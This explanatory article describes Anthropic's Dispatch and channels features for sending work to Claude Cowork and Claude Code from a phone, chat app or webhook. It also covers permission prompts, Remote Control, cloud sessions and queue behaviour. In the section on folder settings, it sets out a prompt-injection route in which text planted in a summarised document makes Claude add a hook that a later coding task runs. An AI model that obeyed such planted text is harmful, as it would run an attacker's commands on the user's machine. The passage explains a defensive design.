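# Dispatch and channels: sending tasks to Claude Cowork and Claude Code from a phone or chat app

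## Claude Code, Cowork and the ways to reach them from elsewhere

Dispatch and channels let users give work to Claude, the American company Anthropic's AI model, from somewhere other than the computer that does the work. Anthropic released both features in March 2026. Dispatch belongs to Claude Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office work. A user writes a task in the Claude phone app, and Claude carries it out on the user's desktop computer with the files and programs there. Channels belong to Claude Code, a sister product for programmers. They bring messages from chat apps such as Telegram and Discord, and alerts from other software, into a copy of Claude Code that is already running.

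In both products, Claude can delete files, send email and run programs. Anthropic first designed them for a user who sits at the screen and approves such steps one by one. A user who is away from the computer, such as on a train, can't do that in the same way. Unless the user can approve steps from a phone or software handles the approvals, Claude has to stop and wait.

### What happens in one small task

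Suppose a programmer opens Claude Code in a project folder and types a message telling it to fix a failing date test and let the team know. Claude Code passes the message to the model, along with a list of actions the model may request. The model first requests a run of the project's tests. Claude Code runs them and returns the output, which shows a function writing the month before the day. The model then requests the file, a change to one line and a second run of the tests, which pass. Finally, it requests that a short note be sent on Slack, the workplace chat service, then reports back to the programmer and stops.

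An agent is an AI model that carries out a task like this by taking actions in a loop, reading the result of each before choosing the next. A tool call is the model's request for the software to perform a single action, such as a file edit or a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). The model only produces text, and Claude Code carries out the actions it requests, so Claude Code is the natural place to check each request before acting on it.

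The most familiar check is the permission prompt, a request for a person to allow or deny a tool call before it runs. In the example, the programmer would probably see one each for the test command, the edit and the Slack note, but none for reading the file. A session is the whole run, including its conversation, its files and the permissions the programmer granted during it.

Claude Code can connect to an outside service such as Slack through an MCP server, a program that uses a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. In this setup, Claude starts the exchange by calling the server when it has something to post. A channel works in the other direction. Anthropic defines it as an MCP server that pushes events into a running session, so a message from the user's phone or a report of a failed build can prompt Claude to start working.

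### Built for somebody at the desk

Programmers use Claude Code, the older of the two products, to write, test and fix software. They can use it in a terminal (a window for typed commands), a code editor or Anthropic's desktop app. Anthropic released it on 24 February 2025 as a research preview, the company's label for an early feature that is still changing, and made it generally available on 22 May (*Release Notes*, 2025).

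Cowork followed on 12 January 2026. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) describe it as a way to bring Claude Code's abilities to knowledge work beyond coding. It ran on the user's Mac inside an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer within the real one, and had direct access to local files. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork breaks off the laptop and onto your phone*, Anthropic sampled 1.2 million sessions from the second half of May and found that 33.4% were business processes such as reconciling spreadsheets and building reports, 16.4% were content and copywriting, and 8.7% were software development.

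Users of both products had to stay near their computers. The software ran on the user's own machine, so it stopped when the machine slept or the user quit the program. It also asked for permission to act. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the original default required approval for every file write and shell command, so a user could not start a large task and walk away. A session that reaches a permission prompt pauses until somebody answers, so if the user left for an hour, Claude could spend that hour waiting for approval to create a folder.

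These are separate obstacles, and a feature can remove one and leave the other. Connecting from a phone doesn't help if the computer is asleep, and a task running on an always-on server still pauses at a prompt until someone answers it.

### OpenClaw

People could already message an agent on their own computer before Anthropic offered a way to do it. Press coverage of Dispatch and channels repeatedly mentioned OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own machines and control through chat apps. VentureBeat described it as a framework that lets AI models control computers and use tools autonomously, and said it suddenly became popular in early 2026. Other developers built variants that the community calls "claws". In mid-March, the chipmaker Nvidia released NemoClaw, which makes OpenClaw easier to install and adds security controls. VentureBeat wrote that the open-source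 community had essentially created the market Anthropic was now entering. One user it quoted welcomed Anthropic's version for people who don't know how to set up OpenClaw or don't want to.

Other outlets made the same connection. The Decoder's *Anthropic turns Claude Code into an always-on AI agent* linked channels to the "hype around OpenClaw", and Gadgetbyte Nepal made the claim in its headline, *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork dispatch as direct response to OpenClaw*. The timing fits, and OpenClaw's basic setup is more or less a Telegram chat with an agent on one's own machine, but the motive is the journalists' inference. Anthropic's own post about Dispatch, *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026), does not mention OpenClaw.

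Gadgetbyte Nepal also criticized Dispatch because the computer has to stay on with the app open. The criticism is fair to Dispatch but a little generous to OpenClaw, which, like any self-hosted agent, also needs a machine that stays on. OpenClaw's users do have more choice about which machine to use.

### The releases of 2026

Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's release notes, and those for auto mode come from its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Pro and Max are Anthropic's paid plans for individuals. In March, Pro started at $17 a month and Max at $100. Team and Enterprise are its plans for organisations.

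- 12 January: Cowork, as a research preview for Max subscribers on macOS. Pro subscribers got it four days later.
- 25 February: scheduled tasks in Cowork.
- Late February: Remote Control, for steering a Claude Code session from a phone or browser.
- 17 March: Dispatch, for Max subscribers, with Pro to follow within two days.
- 19 March: channels, as a research preview in Claude Code.
- 23 March: computer use in Cowork and Claude Code, with which Claude operates the screen, mouse and keyboard directly. Anthropic extended Dispatch to Claude Code in the same announcement.
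- 9 April: general release of Cowork on macOS and Windows.
- 23 June: Claude Tag, with which Team and Enterprise users delegate tasks to Claude in Slack.
- 7 July: Cowork on the web and on phones, with sessions on Anthropic's servers.
- 14 August: auto mode, in which a classifier and not a person decides whether a tool call may run, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans.
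- 16 September: Anthropic began to merge Cowork with ordinary chat.
- Last week of October: on the same three plans, auto mode began to become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps.

The Claude Code changelog (Anthropic, 2026) lists the `--channels` option under version 2.1.80, released on 19 March. Version 2.1.81, released a day later, added permission relay, which forwards permission prompts through a channel to the user's phone. Channels therefore date from the 19th, though the two releases can make the date look uncertain. For the first day, a user who was out could send Claude work through a channel but could not approve any of it there.

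### Remote Control

Remote Control's release date is known less exactly. VibeCodeHQ's *Claude Cowork Gets Dispatch*, from a minor site, puts it in late February, and MacStories' *Hands-On with Claude Dispatch for Cowork* described it as recently released on 17 March. The version numbers are consistent with this, since Remote Control needs Claude Code 2.1.51 or later and Claude Code had reached 2.1.75 by 13 March.

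MacStories described Dispatch as closely related to Remote Control. Remote Control lets a programmer continue a session that is already open at their desk from another device, and keeps the conversation in sync across devices. With Dispatch, the user writes to one long-running conversation, which starts other sessions as needed and sends back the results.

Letting a phone connect directly to a computer is risky. A program on the computer must open a port, a numbered entry point for network connections, and anyone on the internet who finds the port can try to connect through it. Home routers and company firewalls usually block incoming connections for this reason.

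Remote Control links a phone or browser to a session on the computer through Anthropic's servers, so the two devices never contact each other directly. Anthropic's *Continue local sessions from any device with Remote Control* explains that the session makes only outgoing requests over HTTPS, the protocol used for secure web pages, and that the computer never opens an inbound port. The session registers with the servers and then polls them, repeatedly checking for work. The servers pass the user's messages to the session over a connection the session opened, and the answers return the same way. The link relies on several short-lived credentials, each valid for a single purpose.

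This keeps out a stranger who scans the internet for open ports, but it can't verify who is holding the phone. The session appears in the session list of the user's Claude account, so access to the session now depends on access to the account. In June, Anthropic gave administrators of Team and Enterprise plans a way to require members to verify a device before using it to view or steer a local session. On those plans, Remote Control is off until an administrator enables it.

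Files and programs stay on the user's machine, although messages pass through Anthropic's servers, as they do in any Claude Code session. If the machine sleeps, the session reconnects once the machine is back online. If the machine stays awake but loses its network for more than about ten minutes, the session times out and the process exits. Closing the terminal also ends the session.

Anthropic has since made Remote Control less dependent on what the user set up before leaving. *What's new* (2026) lists phone notifications in mid-April, for when a long task finishes or Claude needs the user. In August, Anthropic added a card on the phone for every machine running the `claude remote-control` command, and the user can start a new session on a machine from its card. This makes Remote Control fairly similar to Dispatch for programming work. In November, Anthropic (2026) stopped connected devices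 from moving a Remote Control session to another folder.

### Work that outlasts the laptop

Closing a laptop normally puts it to sleep, which stops any tasks running on it. For work that has to continue, Anthropic offers cloud sessions, which run on a remote server, by default one that Anthropic manages. Programmers got them first, as *Claude Code on the web*. The user connects a code repository on GitHub and describes the task, and Claude works on it in an isolated environment. Anthropic moved these sessions from preview to general release on 23 September 2026.

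Cowork gained the same ability on 7 July. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web* gives the example of preparing for a Monday client meeting, with the task scheduled for six in the morning. Claude reads the email threads, transcripts and recent news, builds a briefing document and leaves a follow-up email as an unsent draft. None of the user's devices needs to be online, but work with local files and the local browser still needs the desktop app. Bonggolto (2026), in *Claude Cowork lands on web and mobile*, reported that Cowork tasks now run in the cloud by default and that desktop app users can switch back to local processing.

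Dispatch requires the computer to be awake and the Claude Desktop app to be open while Claude works, according to Anthropic's help page for the feature, *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork*. A cloud session, by contrast, keeps going when the computer is off. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its documentation for the phone app. Some of the July coverage confused the two, including an article in The Next Web that wrongly said Dispatch "lets work continue while the laptop is closed".

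From July, subscribers could send Cowork a task from their phone in two similar-looking ways, and The Next Web seems to have attributed the abilities of one to the other. Anthropic's July announcement doesn't mention Dispatch, and its wording may have added to the confusion. It says that until that day Cowork "lived on your laptop" and work stopped when the user stepped away. Dotson (2026), in *Anthropic brings Cowork out of the desktop and onto web and mobile*, likewise wrote that users who left their computer lost track of the task. But Dispatch had let users step away since March, as long as they left the computer awake.

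Scheduled tasks can run on the user's computer or in the cloud. The user sets a schedule once, such as every weekday morning, and Claude starts the work without another message. In Claude Code, these tasks can run in the terminal, in the desktop app or in the cloud. Anthropic calls the cloud version a routine, which a GitHub event or a request from another program can also start. Cowork's scheduled tasks needed the user's computer when Anthropic introduced them in February, but since July they can run without it.

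Slack is simpler. A team member mentions @Claude in a conversation and the work runs on Anthropic's servers. (Slack calls its chat rooms "channels", which have nothing to do with the channels of Claude Code.)

| Route | What starts the work | Where it runs | Does it survive a closed laptop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatch | A message in the Claude phone or desktop app | The user's computer, in Cowork or Claude Code | No. The computer must be awake with Claude Desktop open |
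| Channels | A chat message, or an alert from other software | The user's computer, in a Claude Code session that is already open | No. Events arrive only while the session is open |
| Remote Control | A message to a session from a browser or the phone app | The user's computer, in Claude Code | The work stops, and the session reconnects when the machine wakes |
| Cloud sessions | A task from a browser, phone or desktop | A remote server, by default Anthropic's | Yes |
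| Slack | A mention of @Claude | Anthropic's servers | Yes |
| Scheduled tasks | The clock | The user's computer or Anthropic's servers | Only on the servers |

The last column assumes the work runs on the laptop, but it can run on another machine. Someone who wants a channel to respond at any hour can keep Claude Code running in the background on a computer that never sleeps. Dispatch has a setting that keeps the desktop awake.

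Every option in the table that keeps working when the laptop is closed runs without the laptop, which rules out some tasks. A cloud session can't open a spreadsheet that exists only on the office computer, or click through an accounting program that has no connection to Claude. Dispatch can do both, but the same access makes its mistakes more harmful.

### Dispatch and channels since September

Anthropic's recent releases lean towards the cloud. On 16 September it began merging "Chat" and "Cowork", so users can do everything Cowork does from any conversation with Claude and no longer choose between the two before they type. Existing chats, tasks and projects carry over. Anthropic started with Pro and Max plans, and by late in the year its *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* listed Cowork on web and mobile for every paid plan, though in beta on Team and only with an owner's consent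 on Enterprise.

Anthropic has since narrowed access to Dispatch. The help page now describes it as a limited beta on some individual plans, closed to new users. People who already have it can keep it "for now", with no stated end date, and Anthropic directs everyone else to Cowork in the cloud.

Other Anthropic products keep parts of Dispatch's design. On 21 October Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude Duet, a separate app in which Claude works as a proactive agent. Anthropic's *Articles* (2026) list a beta of Claude projects for Team and Enterprise plans on 30 November. Anthropic describes a project in Claude Code as one conversation in which the user gives Claude a stream of related tasks, and Claude runs them as parallel cloud sessions with shared instructions and memory. This resembles Dispatch's arrangement of one conversation and many sessions, except that the sessions run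 in the cloud instead of on the user's computer.

Channels have changed less and remain a research preview. Anthropic warns that the way to turn them on may change. The preview began with Telegram and Discord and now includes iMessage. Individual subscribers can turn on a channel for any session they start, but on Team and Enterprise plans an owner must enable channels first.

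## How Dispatch turns a phone message into work on a desktop

Suppose a programmer on a train sends one message from the Claude phone app, asking Claude to fix the login bug and draft a status update for the team. The code is on a computer at home, and Claude does programming and office work in two different products. Dispatch puts one long-running Claude conversation, the Dispatch agent, in charge of others. The agent receives the message and starts a separate session, or child task, for each piece of work.

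### Getting the computer ready

The user has to set up the computer before leaving it. Anthropic explains in its December 2026 documentation that the computer registers as a Dispatch host, a machine the phone app can send work to, whenever Claude Desktop is running. During setup, the user opens Dispatch from the side panel in Cowork and turns on two switches. One gives Claude access to files, and the other keeps the computer awake, although the screen can still turn off, according to Anthropic's *Remote control your computer with Dispatch*.

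When Dispatch launched in March, MacStories found that the user also had to scan a QR code to pair the phone with the Mac. Anthropic's current setup steps don't include this step.

Dispatch uses whatever the user has already set up in Cowork, including file access, plugins (packages that add tools and instructions) and connectors. A connector is an MCP server that links Claude to an outside service such as Slack, Gmail or Google Drive. It has a graphical setup screen, so the user doesn't have to edit settings files.

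### From one message to several sessions

The programmer's message joins a single conversation shared by the phone and the desktop. The Dispatch agent decides how to divide the work into child tasks and starts them. Here it would probably start a Claude Code session for the login bug and a Cowork session for the status update.

According to Anthropic, typical work for Claude Code includes bug fixes, test runs, updates to the outside code a program relies on, and pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase that other programmers can review before accepting. Research, documents and spreadsheets stay in Cowork. The user can also ask for a Claude Code session directly, so that the Dispatch agent doesn't have to choose between the two.

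A Claude Code task runs in a workspace, a folder of code that the user has already set up in Claude Code. A Cowork task runs in a project, which supplies background material for related work. The user can name the workspace or project in the message. Otherwise, the Dispatch agent chooses from what is available. If the user has three apps on the computer, each with its own login page, it helps to say which one has the bug.

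The Dispatch agent can run many child tasks at once, but a child task can't start children of its own. Anthropic doesn't give a reason for this limit. One effect is that all child tasks appear in one group in the desktop sidebar, so the user can see what is running without searching through layers of sessions.

Every task in the sidebar has a status. Anthropic's *Run tasks in the background with Dispatch* listed the six below as of July 2026.

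| Status | What it means |
|---|---|
| Running | Claude is working on the task |
| Awaiting input | Claude needs more information before it can go on |
| Awaiting answer | Claude has asked the user a question |
| Completed | The task has finished |
| Error | A problem stopped the task |
| Archived | The user has marked the task as done and put it away |

A task marked "Completed" may be missing steps that Claude set out to do. If a task needs permission for an action and the user doesn't respond within ten minutes, Dispatch refuses the action and the task continues without it. If the programmer misses Claude's request to run the tests because the train is in a tunnel, the bug fix could come back finished but untested.

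Claude sends the outcome back to the thread without listing every step. For the login bug, it might report a pull request, and for the status update it would return a draft. The phone shows a notification when a task finishes or needs approval. A user who wants more detail can open the child task on the desktop to read the full transcript and see the files it produced. The user can then write to that session directly or have the Dispatch agent start another task from the result.

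Anthropic gives the example of a report on competitors. The user asks Claude from a phone to read a spreadsheet of rival companies and their prices, search the web for changes in the last 90 days and save a report to Google Drive. In the sample reply, Claude summarises its findings on six companies and mentions that one has raised a monthly price from $29 to $39 per user, while the spreadsheet still has the old figure. The user can then ask Claude to post the main findings on Slack or to repeat the report every Monday.

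This demonstration shows the kind of message that suits Dispatch. The user states what to read, where to look and what form the result should take, because Claude will do most of the work before the user looks at the phone again. Anthropic also suggests including a file's location when the user knows it, since several files may have similar names. The demonstration doesn't show how often such a task succeeds.

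### What carries over between tasks

The thread never resets, so the next morning the programmer could ask Claude to make the same fix on the sign-up page without describing the login bug again. Files carry over too, so a user can ask for a document, then ask Claude to turn it into a briefing, and later request edits from the desktop.

Child tasks are more isolated from one another. Product Compass, a newsletter for product managers, ran several at once soon after Dispatch came out. According to its *The Claude Dispatch Guide*, each task had its own context and shared nothing with the others unless the user arranged it. In the login example, the session writing the status update wouldn't know how the other session had fixed the bug. If the programmer wants the update to describe the fix, it is safer to ask for the update after the bug is fixed.

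The Dispatch agent therefore has to include everything each child needs to know in that child's instructions. The newsletter's author found that these instructions were sometimes imprecise, but they improved when the author first asked the Dispatch agent to read CLAUDE.md, a file where users keep standing instructions for Claude.

Anthropic also offers memory, stored notes about the user's projects and preferences that the user can view, edit and delete. Its help pages seem to disagree about whether memory works in Dispatch. Anthropic says on the Dispatch page that Claude remembers past work and carries context across sessions. But it says on its page about Cowork in the cloud that sessions running locally on the user's computer don't use memory, and Dispatch runs its tasks locally. Both statements could be true if the main Dispatch conversation has memory and the child tasks don't, but Anthropic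 doesn't say so.

### Why some coding tasks ignore a folder's settings

A folder of code can also hold settings for Claude Code, including CLAUDE.md, MCP servers, plugins, rules about which actions need permission, and hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain moments, such as after every file edit). Claude Code applies these settings when a user starts a session from the Code tab of the desktop app.

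A Claude Code task that comes from Dispatch ignores them if Cowork can also reach the folder. Anthropic says this is because a Cowork task could have changed them.

A document that Cowork is summarising in the folder could contain a prompt injection, text that an attacker has planted to make Claude follow the attacker's instructions. The text might tell Claude to add a hook to the folder's settings. This would look harmless because Cowork only edits a file, but if the next Claude Code task in that folder used the settings, it would run the attacker's command. Dispatch's coding tasks ignore the settings, so an attacker can't use one task to plant a command for another to run this way.

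Under this rule, the coding task also loses the project's own instructions, such as how to run its tests, and any prohibitions the user wrote for that folder. A user who depends on those settings can start the session from the Code tab instead. Asking the Dispatch agent to read CLAUDE.md might bring back some of the instructions, but it would also bring back anything a Cowork task had added to the file. Anthropic did not mention the rule in its July documentation, so either the rule or its description is newer.

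### How Claude picks its tools

Claude often has several ways to do the same thing. It could post the status update through the Slack connector, open Slack in a browser, or move the mouse to the Slack app and type. Anthropic has Claude try the most precise tool first. In Claude Code, the order is:

1. A connector, if the user has one for the service.
2. The shell, if a typed command can do the job.
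3. The browser, through an extension called Claude in Chrome, if the user has set it up.
4. Computer use.

Claude Code also has a dedicated tool for testing iPhone apps, which it uses before turning to computer use. According to Anthropic, Cowork follows a similar order, using connectors first, then a browser, and then the screen. The browser can be the user's own Chrome or one inside the Claude Desktop app.

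To fix the login bug, Claude would mostly edit files and run tests from the shell. It might open the login page in a browser to check the fix. It would need to control the screen only if, for example, the bug were in a desktop program that it could not test any other way.

Anthropic describes computer use as the broadest and slowest of Claude's tools. Through a connector, Claude can post a Slack message by sending Slack the text and the name of the conversation. To do the same on the screen, Claude has to find the right window, click on the right conversation, type the message and check that it went through. Each step takes time, and Claude can make a mistake at any of them. Anthropic warned when it launched the feature in March that complex tasks sometimes needed a second try.

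Screen control is also harder to restrict. Through a connector, a user can let Claude read Slack messages freely but require approval before it posts one. With computer use, Claude clicks and types directly in the app, which bypasses those separate permissions. It also works on the user's real desktop, while Claude Code can run shell commands in a sandbox that limits what they can access.

Anthropic partly enforces the order by limiting what Claude can do on the screen. Even with computer use turned on, Claude can look at a web browser but can't click or type in it. In terminals and code editors, it can click but not type. To do more in these programs, it has to use the browser extension or the shell. This leaves computer use for things that no other tool can reach, such as hardware control panels and specialist programs that other software can't connect to. One of Anthropic's examples from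 March was keeping a 3D printing project on track while the user was out.

Computer use is off by default, and the user has to turn it on in the desktop app. On a Mac, the user must also grant two system permissions, one to control the computer and one to record the screen. The user should do this setup before leaving the computer, because if Claude needs the screen while the setting is off, it can only suggest turning it on. In Claude Code sessions that Dispatch starts, permission to use an app expires after 30 minutes.

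Computer use worked only on Macs when it launched in March, according to Engadget's *Claude Code and Cowork can now use your computer*, but it now works on Windows too. On a Mac, Claude can also use approved apps in the background while someone works at the computer.

### Limits

Dispatch needs an awake computer with the Claude Desktop app open, and an internet connection on both the computer and the phone. A cloud session can run without the computer, and can also use the computer's files, browser and apps while the desktop app is open and connected.

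Dispatch gives the user one thread, and they can't start another. Requests about a work project, a tax return and a holiday all go into the same conversation, although the Dispatch agent can create a separate child task for each.

Dispatch works on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans but not on Team or Enterprise, and Anthropic has closed it to new users. As recently as August, it was still open to new users, and Anthropic listed only the Pro and Max plans.

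Anthropic's pages differ on which operating systems Dispatch supports. The December documentation lists macOS and Windows, while a late-October version of the help page also lists Linux, where the desktop app is still in beta. On Linux, Dispatch can work with files, connectors and plugins, but it has no computer use. A Linux user could therefore have Claude fix the login bug and draft the update, but could not have it operate a program that only responds to a mouse and keyboard.

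### Early hands-on tests

Reviewers who tried Dispatch in March and April 2026 mostly found it better at finding and summarising information than at doing things in other apps. They tested an early version, and Anthropic has since changed Dispatch and released many new models, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

MacStories tried 13 tasks on launch day with an iPhone and a Mac Studio, including finding screenshots, summarising a note and an email, adding a web address to a Notion database, opening Apple's Shortcuts app and sending a picture by iMessage. The reviewer gave Dispatch "about a 50/50 shot" of success and concluded that it wasn't reliable enough to use away from the desk. Finding and summarising data on the Mac worked well, but sharing it from Claude did not.

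In one failed task, the reviewer asked for screenshots of the Shortcuts app and Claude returned images with "shortcuts" in the file name. A request for unfinished tasks in the to-do app Todoist ended in an authorization error. Dispatch was also so slow that the reviewer sent several requests before realising that Claude was working on all of them. Thirteen tasks from one person on one day can't establish a success rate. Anthropic didn't release computer use until six days later, so a low score for opening and controlling apps was to be expected.

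A Product Compass writer used Dispatch more heavily, running more than 60 task sessions in 48 hours. The writer had Claude research competitors, draft a page for sponsors and look for gaps in an article, with three tasks running at once, and directed four rounds of changes to an infographic while watching a child at a trampoline park. The writer estimated that about 25 minutes of giving directions produced more than three hours of work by Claude. That total counts Claude's running time across parallel tasks, so it doesn't measure how much time the writer saved, and the writer didn't report how many tasks failed.

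The newsletter is more useful for the problems it records. The author had to approve folder access separately for each child task. Dispatch couldn't pass files between the phone and the computer, so the author synced a folder through Google Drive. Anthropic now says users can open finished files directly on the phone. Claude Code sessions didn't really work either, but the author tested them around 23 March, when Anthropic announced Dispatch for Claude Code, so the feature may have been unfinished.

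Tom's Guide's *I tried Claude's new Cowork feature* gives much less detail. The reviewer sent Claude one task, which the article doesn't identify, and found it done when she returned to her laptop. She doubted the time saved was worth it if she then had to check the work. The article also says there is no Dispatch button, although MacStories had already found one in the sidebars of both apps.

The longest trial lasted a month. Gioino (2026) described it in *I used Claude's new Dispatch feature for a month*, published in the business magazine Fortune at the end of April. Dispatch found files for her, picked out important emails and compiled receipts for expense reports. It had trouble opening Shortcuts and sending a screenshot outside the Claude app. She could sometimes find a file in her downloads folder within seconds, faster than Claude could.

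It is safer not to count Fortune's article as independent confirmation of MacStories' findings, because its tests and results are suspiciously similar. Both reviewers summarised the latest note in a Notion database, listed the notes saved that day, added a web address to the database, summarised the most recent email, asked for a screenshot from earlier in the session and tried to open Shortcuts. Fortune disclosed that its journalists had used generative AI as a research tool for the story. The article also describes Dispatch as still limited to the Max plan, although Anthropic had scheduled the Pro release for within two days of the March launch.

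Gioino's IT department insisted that she use a test laptop for the trial. She left it at the office, always on and unlocked, which she found unnerving. Anthropic's instructions require the computer to be awake but don't mention leaving it unlocked. Leaving it unlocked may matter mainly for tasks that use the screen, but it also lets anyone who walks past the desk use the computer.

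## How channels bring chat messages and alerts into a running session

Dispatch starts a separate session for each task, so the Dispatch agent has to pass along whatever that session needs to know. A channel instead delivers messages to a session that is already open. If a programmer spends the morning on a payment bug with Claude Code and then sends a message through a channel at lunch, it joins the same conversation, in which Claude has already read the relevant files and seen which fixes failed. Anthropic's *Push events into a running session with channels* contrasts this with cloud sessions and Claude in Slack, which start a new session each time.

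The message can come from the programmer's phone or from software, such as a website monitor that has detected a crash. Both kinds of message take nearly the same route.

### The route into the session

A channel is a small program that runs on the same computer as Claude Code. When a session starts, Claude Code launches the channel as a subprocess. The two exchange text over standard input and output, the streams that command-line programs use to read and print text. This link stays inside the computer, so the channel needs another way to get messages from outside, and Anthropic describes two.

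For Telegram and Discord, the user creates a bot, which is a chat account run by a program, and the channel polls the chat service, repeatedly checking for new messages to the bot. As with Remote Control, the computer makes these connections itself, so it doesn't have to open a port to the internet.

To receive alerts, the channel listens on a local port for HTTP requests, the kind a browser sends to a website. Other software sends its alerts to that port as automatic messages called webhooks.

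From there, the steps are the same:

1. The channel puts the message into a notification, a type of MCP message that needs no answer, and passes it to Claude Code.
2. Claude Code adds the text to what the model reads, inside a channel tag that names the source.
3. Claude acts on the message with the tools and permissions the session already has.
4. If the channel is two-way, Claude can call a reply tool, and the channel sends the reply back to where the message came from.

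A one-way channel has no reply tool. It suits alerts, while a chat app needs a two-way channel.

A channel is an MCP server that declares one extra capability, `claude/channel`. Claude Code then listens for the server's notifications. Claude replies through an ordinary MCP tool, like the one it uses to post on Slack. The server can also supply instructions on what events Claude should expect and whether to answer them. Since late March, Claude Code has limited these instructions to 2 KB, or roughly 300 words, according to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026).

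### A failed build

Anthropic's tutorial for developers shows how to create a one-way channel for build failures. A build turns source code into a finished program. Many teams have a server do this automatically after every change, and someone has to find the cause when a build fails.

The channel fits in a single file. Its name is "webhook" and it listens on port 8788. To test it, the programmer sends it an alert with curl, a command-line tool for making web requests. In Anthropic's *Channels reference*, the alert is the text "build failed on main" and a link to the failed run. "Main" is the project's primary version of the code. Claude receives the following, except that the real text has the full link:

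```text
<channel source="webhook" path="/" method="POST">
build failed on main: (link to run 1234)
</channel>
```

Claude Code fills in the source from the channel's configured name. The channel supplies the other two labels, which here only describe the web request. It could supply more useful ones, such as the severity and run number that another of Anthropic's examples attaches to an alert. Label names can contain only letters, digits and underscores. If a developer writes `run-id` instead of `run_id`, the label disappears without an error and Claude never gets the run number.

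The terminal doesn't show the tag. In Anthropic's example, it shows "← webhook: build failed on main" and the link. Below that line, it shows Claude starting to read files or run commands. If Claude changed that part of the code an hour earlier, it can start by checking its own edit.

The build server's alert effectively gives Claude a task, though it contains no written request. Claude has to work out what to do from the conversation and the channel's instructions, which in the tutorial are to read the events and act. A programmer who wants a diagnosis but no changes to the code needs to say so in the instructions, or in the session before leaving.

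The tutorial's channel accepts requests only from the same computer. This makes testing safe, but a build service elsewhere on the internet can't reach the channel. The programmer would need either another program to forward the alerts or a channel that accepts outside connections. The second option brings back the open port that polling avoids.

Because the channel is one-way, Claude can't use it to report what it found. The programmer can read the result at the desk or open the session through Remote Control.

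### A question from Telegram

Suppose the programmer instead messages a Telegram bot from the café to ask whether the tests pass. The channel picks up the question the next time it polls, and the terminal shows it on one line, as it did the alert. Claude runs the tests, then calls the reply tool with its answer and the chat ID, which it copies from the channel tag. In Anthropic's sample code, the channel sends the answer and returns the word "sent" to Claude.

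Anthropic notes that the terminal shows the incoming message, the call to the reply tool and the confirmation, but the text of the reply appears only in Telegram. A colleague at the desk can see which commands Claude ran, but the programmer in the café sees only Claude's explanation of them. In Remote Control, the whole conversation appears on both devices.

Sending a reply is a tool call, so it can trigger a permission prompt. In one of Anthropic's tests, a user who approves actions by hand asks Claude over a channel to list some files. Claude lists them without asking, because this only reads from the disk, but it needs permission to send the list back. Someone who leaves the desk without trying this first could get no answer even though Claude has finished the work. Sending a trial message before leaving brings up the prompt while the user is still there to answer it. Channels with permission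 relay can also forward the prompt to the phone.

### Queues and lost messages

Messages wait in a queue and Claude takes them in order. If several arrive while Claude is busy, Claude Code delivers them together on the next turn and Claude handles them as a group. For example, if a build fails twice and then succeeds while Claude is working on something else, Claude gets all three alerts at once and can see that the problem has gone away.

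Grouping works less well for unrelated messages. An alert that the website is down has to wait until Claude finishes its current work, even if that is a routine clean-up of old code. Anthropic recommends separate sessions for independent streams of events. Corrections from the user's phone also join the queue, so if the user writes "use the test database" a minute after the original request, Claude may already have used the other one.

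Claude Code also discards a message, without returning an error, if the session hasn't registered the server as a channel or an organisation's policy blocks the channel. Claude Code never acknowledges notifications, so the channel can confirm that it has written a message to the stream, but not that Claude has read it.

In the tutorial's code, the channel returns "ok" to the build server after passing the alert to Claude Code, whether Claude Code delivers the alert or discards it.

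| State of the tutorial's channel | What the build server gets back | Does Claude get the alert? |
|---|---|---|
| Running, and registered for this session | "ok" | Yes, on its next turn |
| Running, but not registered or blocked by policy | "ok" | No |
| Not running | Connection refused | No |

A programmer can easily end up in the middle row by forgetting to name the channel when starting a session. Claude Code launches every MCP server in the user's configuration file, but accepts messages only from those the user also names at startup. The channel therefore runs and accepts alerts but delivers none of them. A complete failure is easier to notice because the build server gets an error.

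Anthropic suggests that developers who need confirmation have the channel track each event and give Claude a tool for reporting back. In a chat, a reply from Claude roughly confirms that the message arrived, but no reply could mean that Claude is still working, that it is waiting at a permission prompt, or that the message never arrived. If the sender tries again while the first copy is still in the queue, Claude could do the job twice, which may be harmless for a test run but not for a payment or an email.

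### Keeping the session open

Messages reach Claude only while the session is open, so a channel that works at any hour needs a session that stays open. If Claude Code exits during the night, the morning's alerts can't reach Claude until somebody restarts it, and a chat bot can't reply to warn the user.

An unattended session can also stall when Claude asks the user, in the terminal, to choose between options or approve a plan. When Claude Code runs without an interactive terminal, it turns off the tools that ask these questions so the session doesn't wait for an answer. In late March, Anthropic turned off multiple-choice questions and planning tools whenever channels were active. The newer guide mentions this restriction only for the non-interactive mode.

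Home-made channels don't work in that mode during the preview because they need a special development option, which Anthropic says Claude Code ignores without an interactive session. In an interactive session, Claude Code responds to the option by showing a full-screen warning at startup and waiting for the user to accept it. A script that restarts Claude Code after a crash would probably stop at this warning, so someone who built their own alert channel can't easily leave it to recover by itself.

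Instead of relying on a channel, Claude can check for news on a timer. For example, a scheduled task in the session could check the build server every ten minutes. Claude would learn of a failure later than it would through a channel, and many checks would find nothing new. But if a channel lost the alert about a failed build, the next scheduled check could still find the failure.

### Supported channels in late 2026

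Anthropic's late-November guide lists channels for three chat apps and a demonstration channel called fakechat. Each channel is a plugin that needs Bun, a program that runs JavaScript.

| Channel | How it exchanges messages | What the user has to set up |
|---|---|---|
| Telegram | Through a bot, which the channel polls | A bot from Telegram's BotFather account, and its access token |
| Discord | Through a bot on a Discord server | A bot with permission to read message content, its token, and an invitation to the server |
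| iMessage | Reads the Mac's message database and replies through AppleScript, Apple's automation language | A Mac, with permission for the terminal to read the whole disk and control Messages |
| fakechat | Through a chat page in a browser on the same computer | Nothing beyond the plugin |

iMessage works without a bot. The user sends a message to themselves from any device signed in to their Apple account, and it reaches Claude. The convenience comes at a price, because macOS has no separate permission for the message database. The user has to grant Full Disk Access to the terminal or whichever other app launched the channel. Telegram and Discord have a longer setup, including a pairing step that ties the bot to the user's own account, but they don't need this access.

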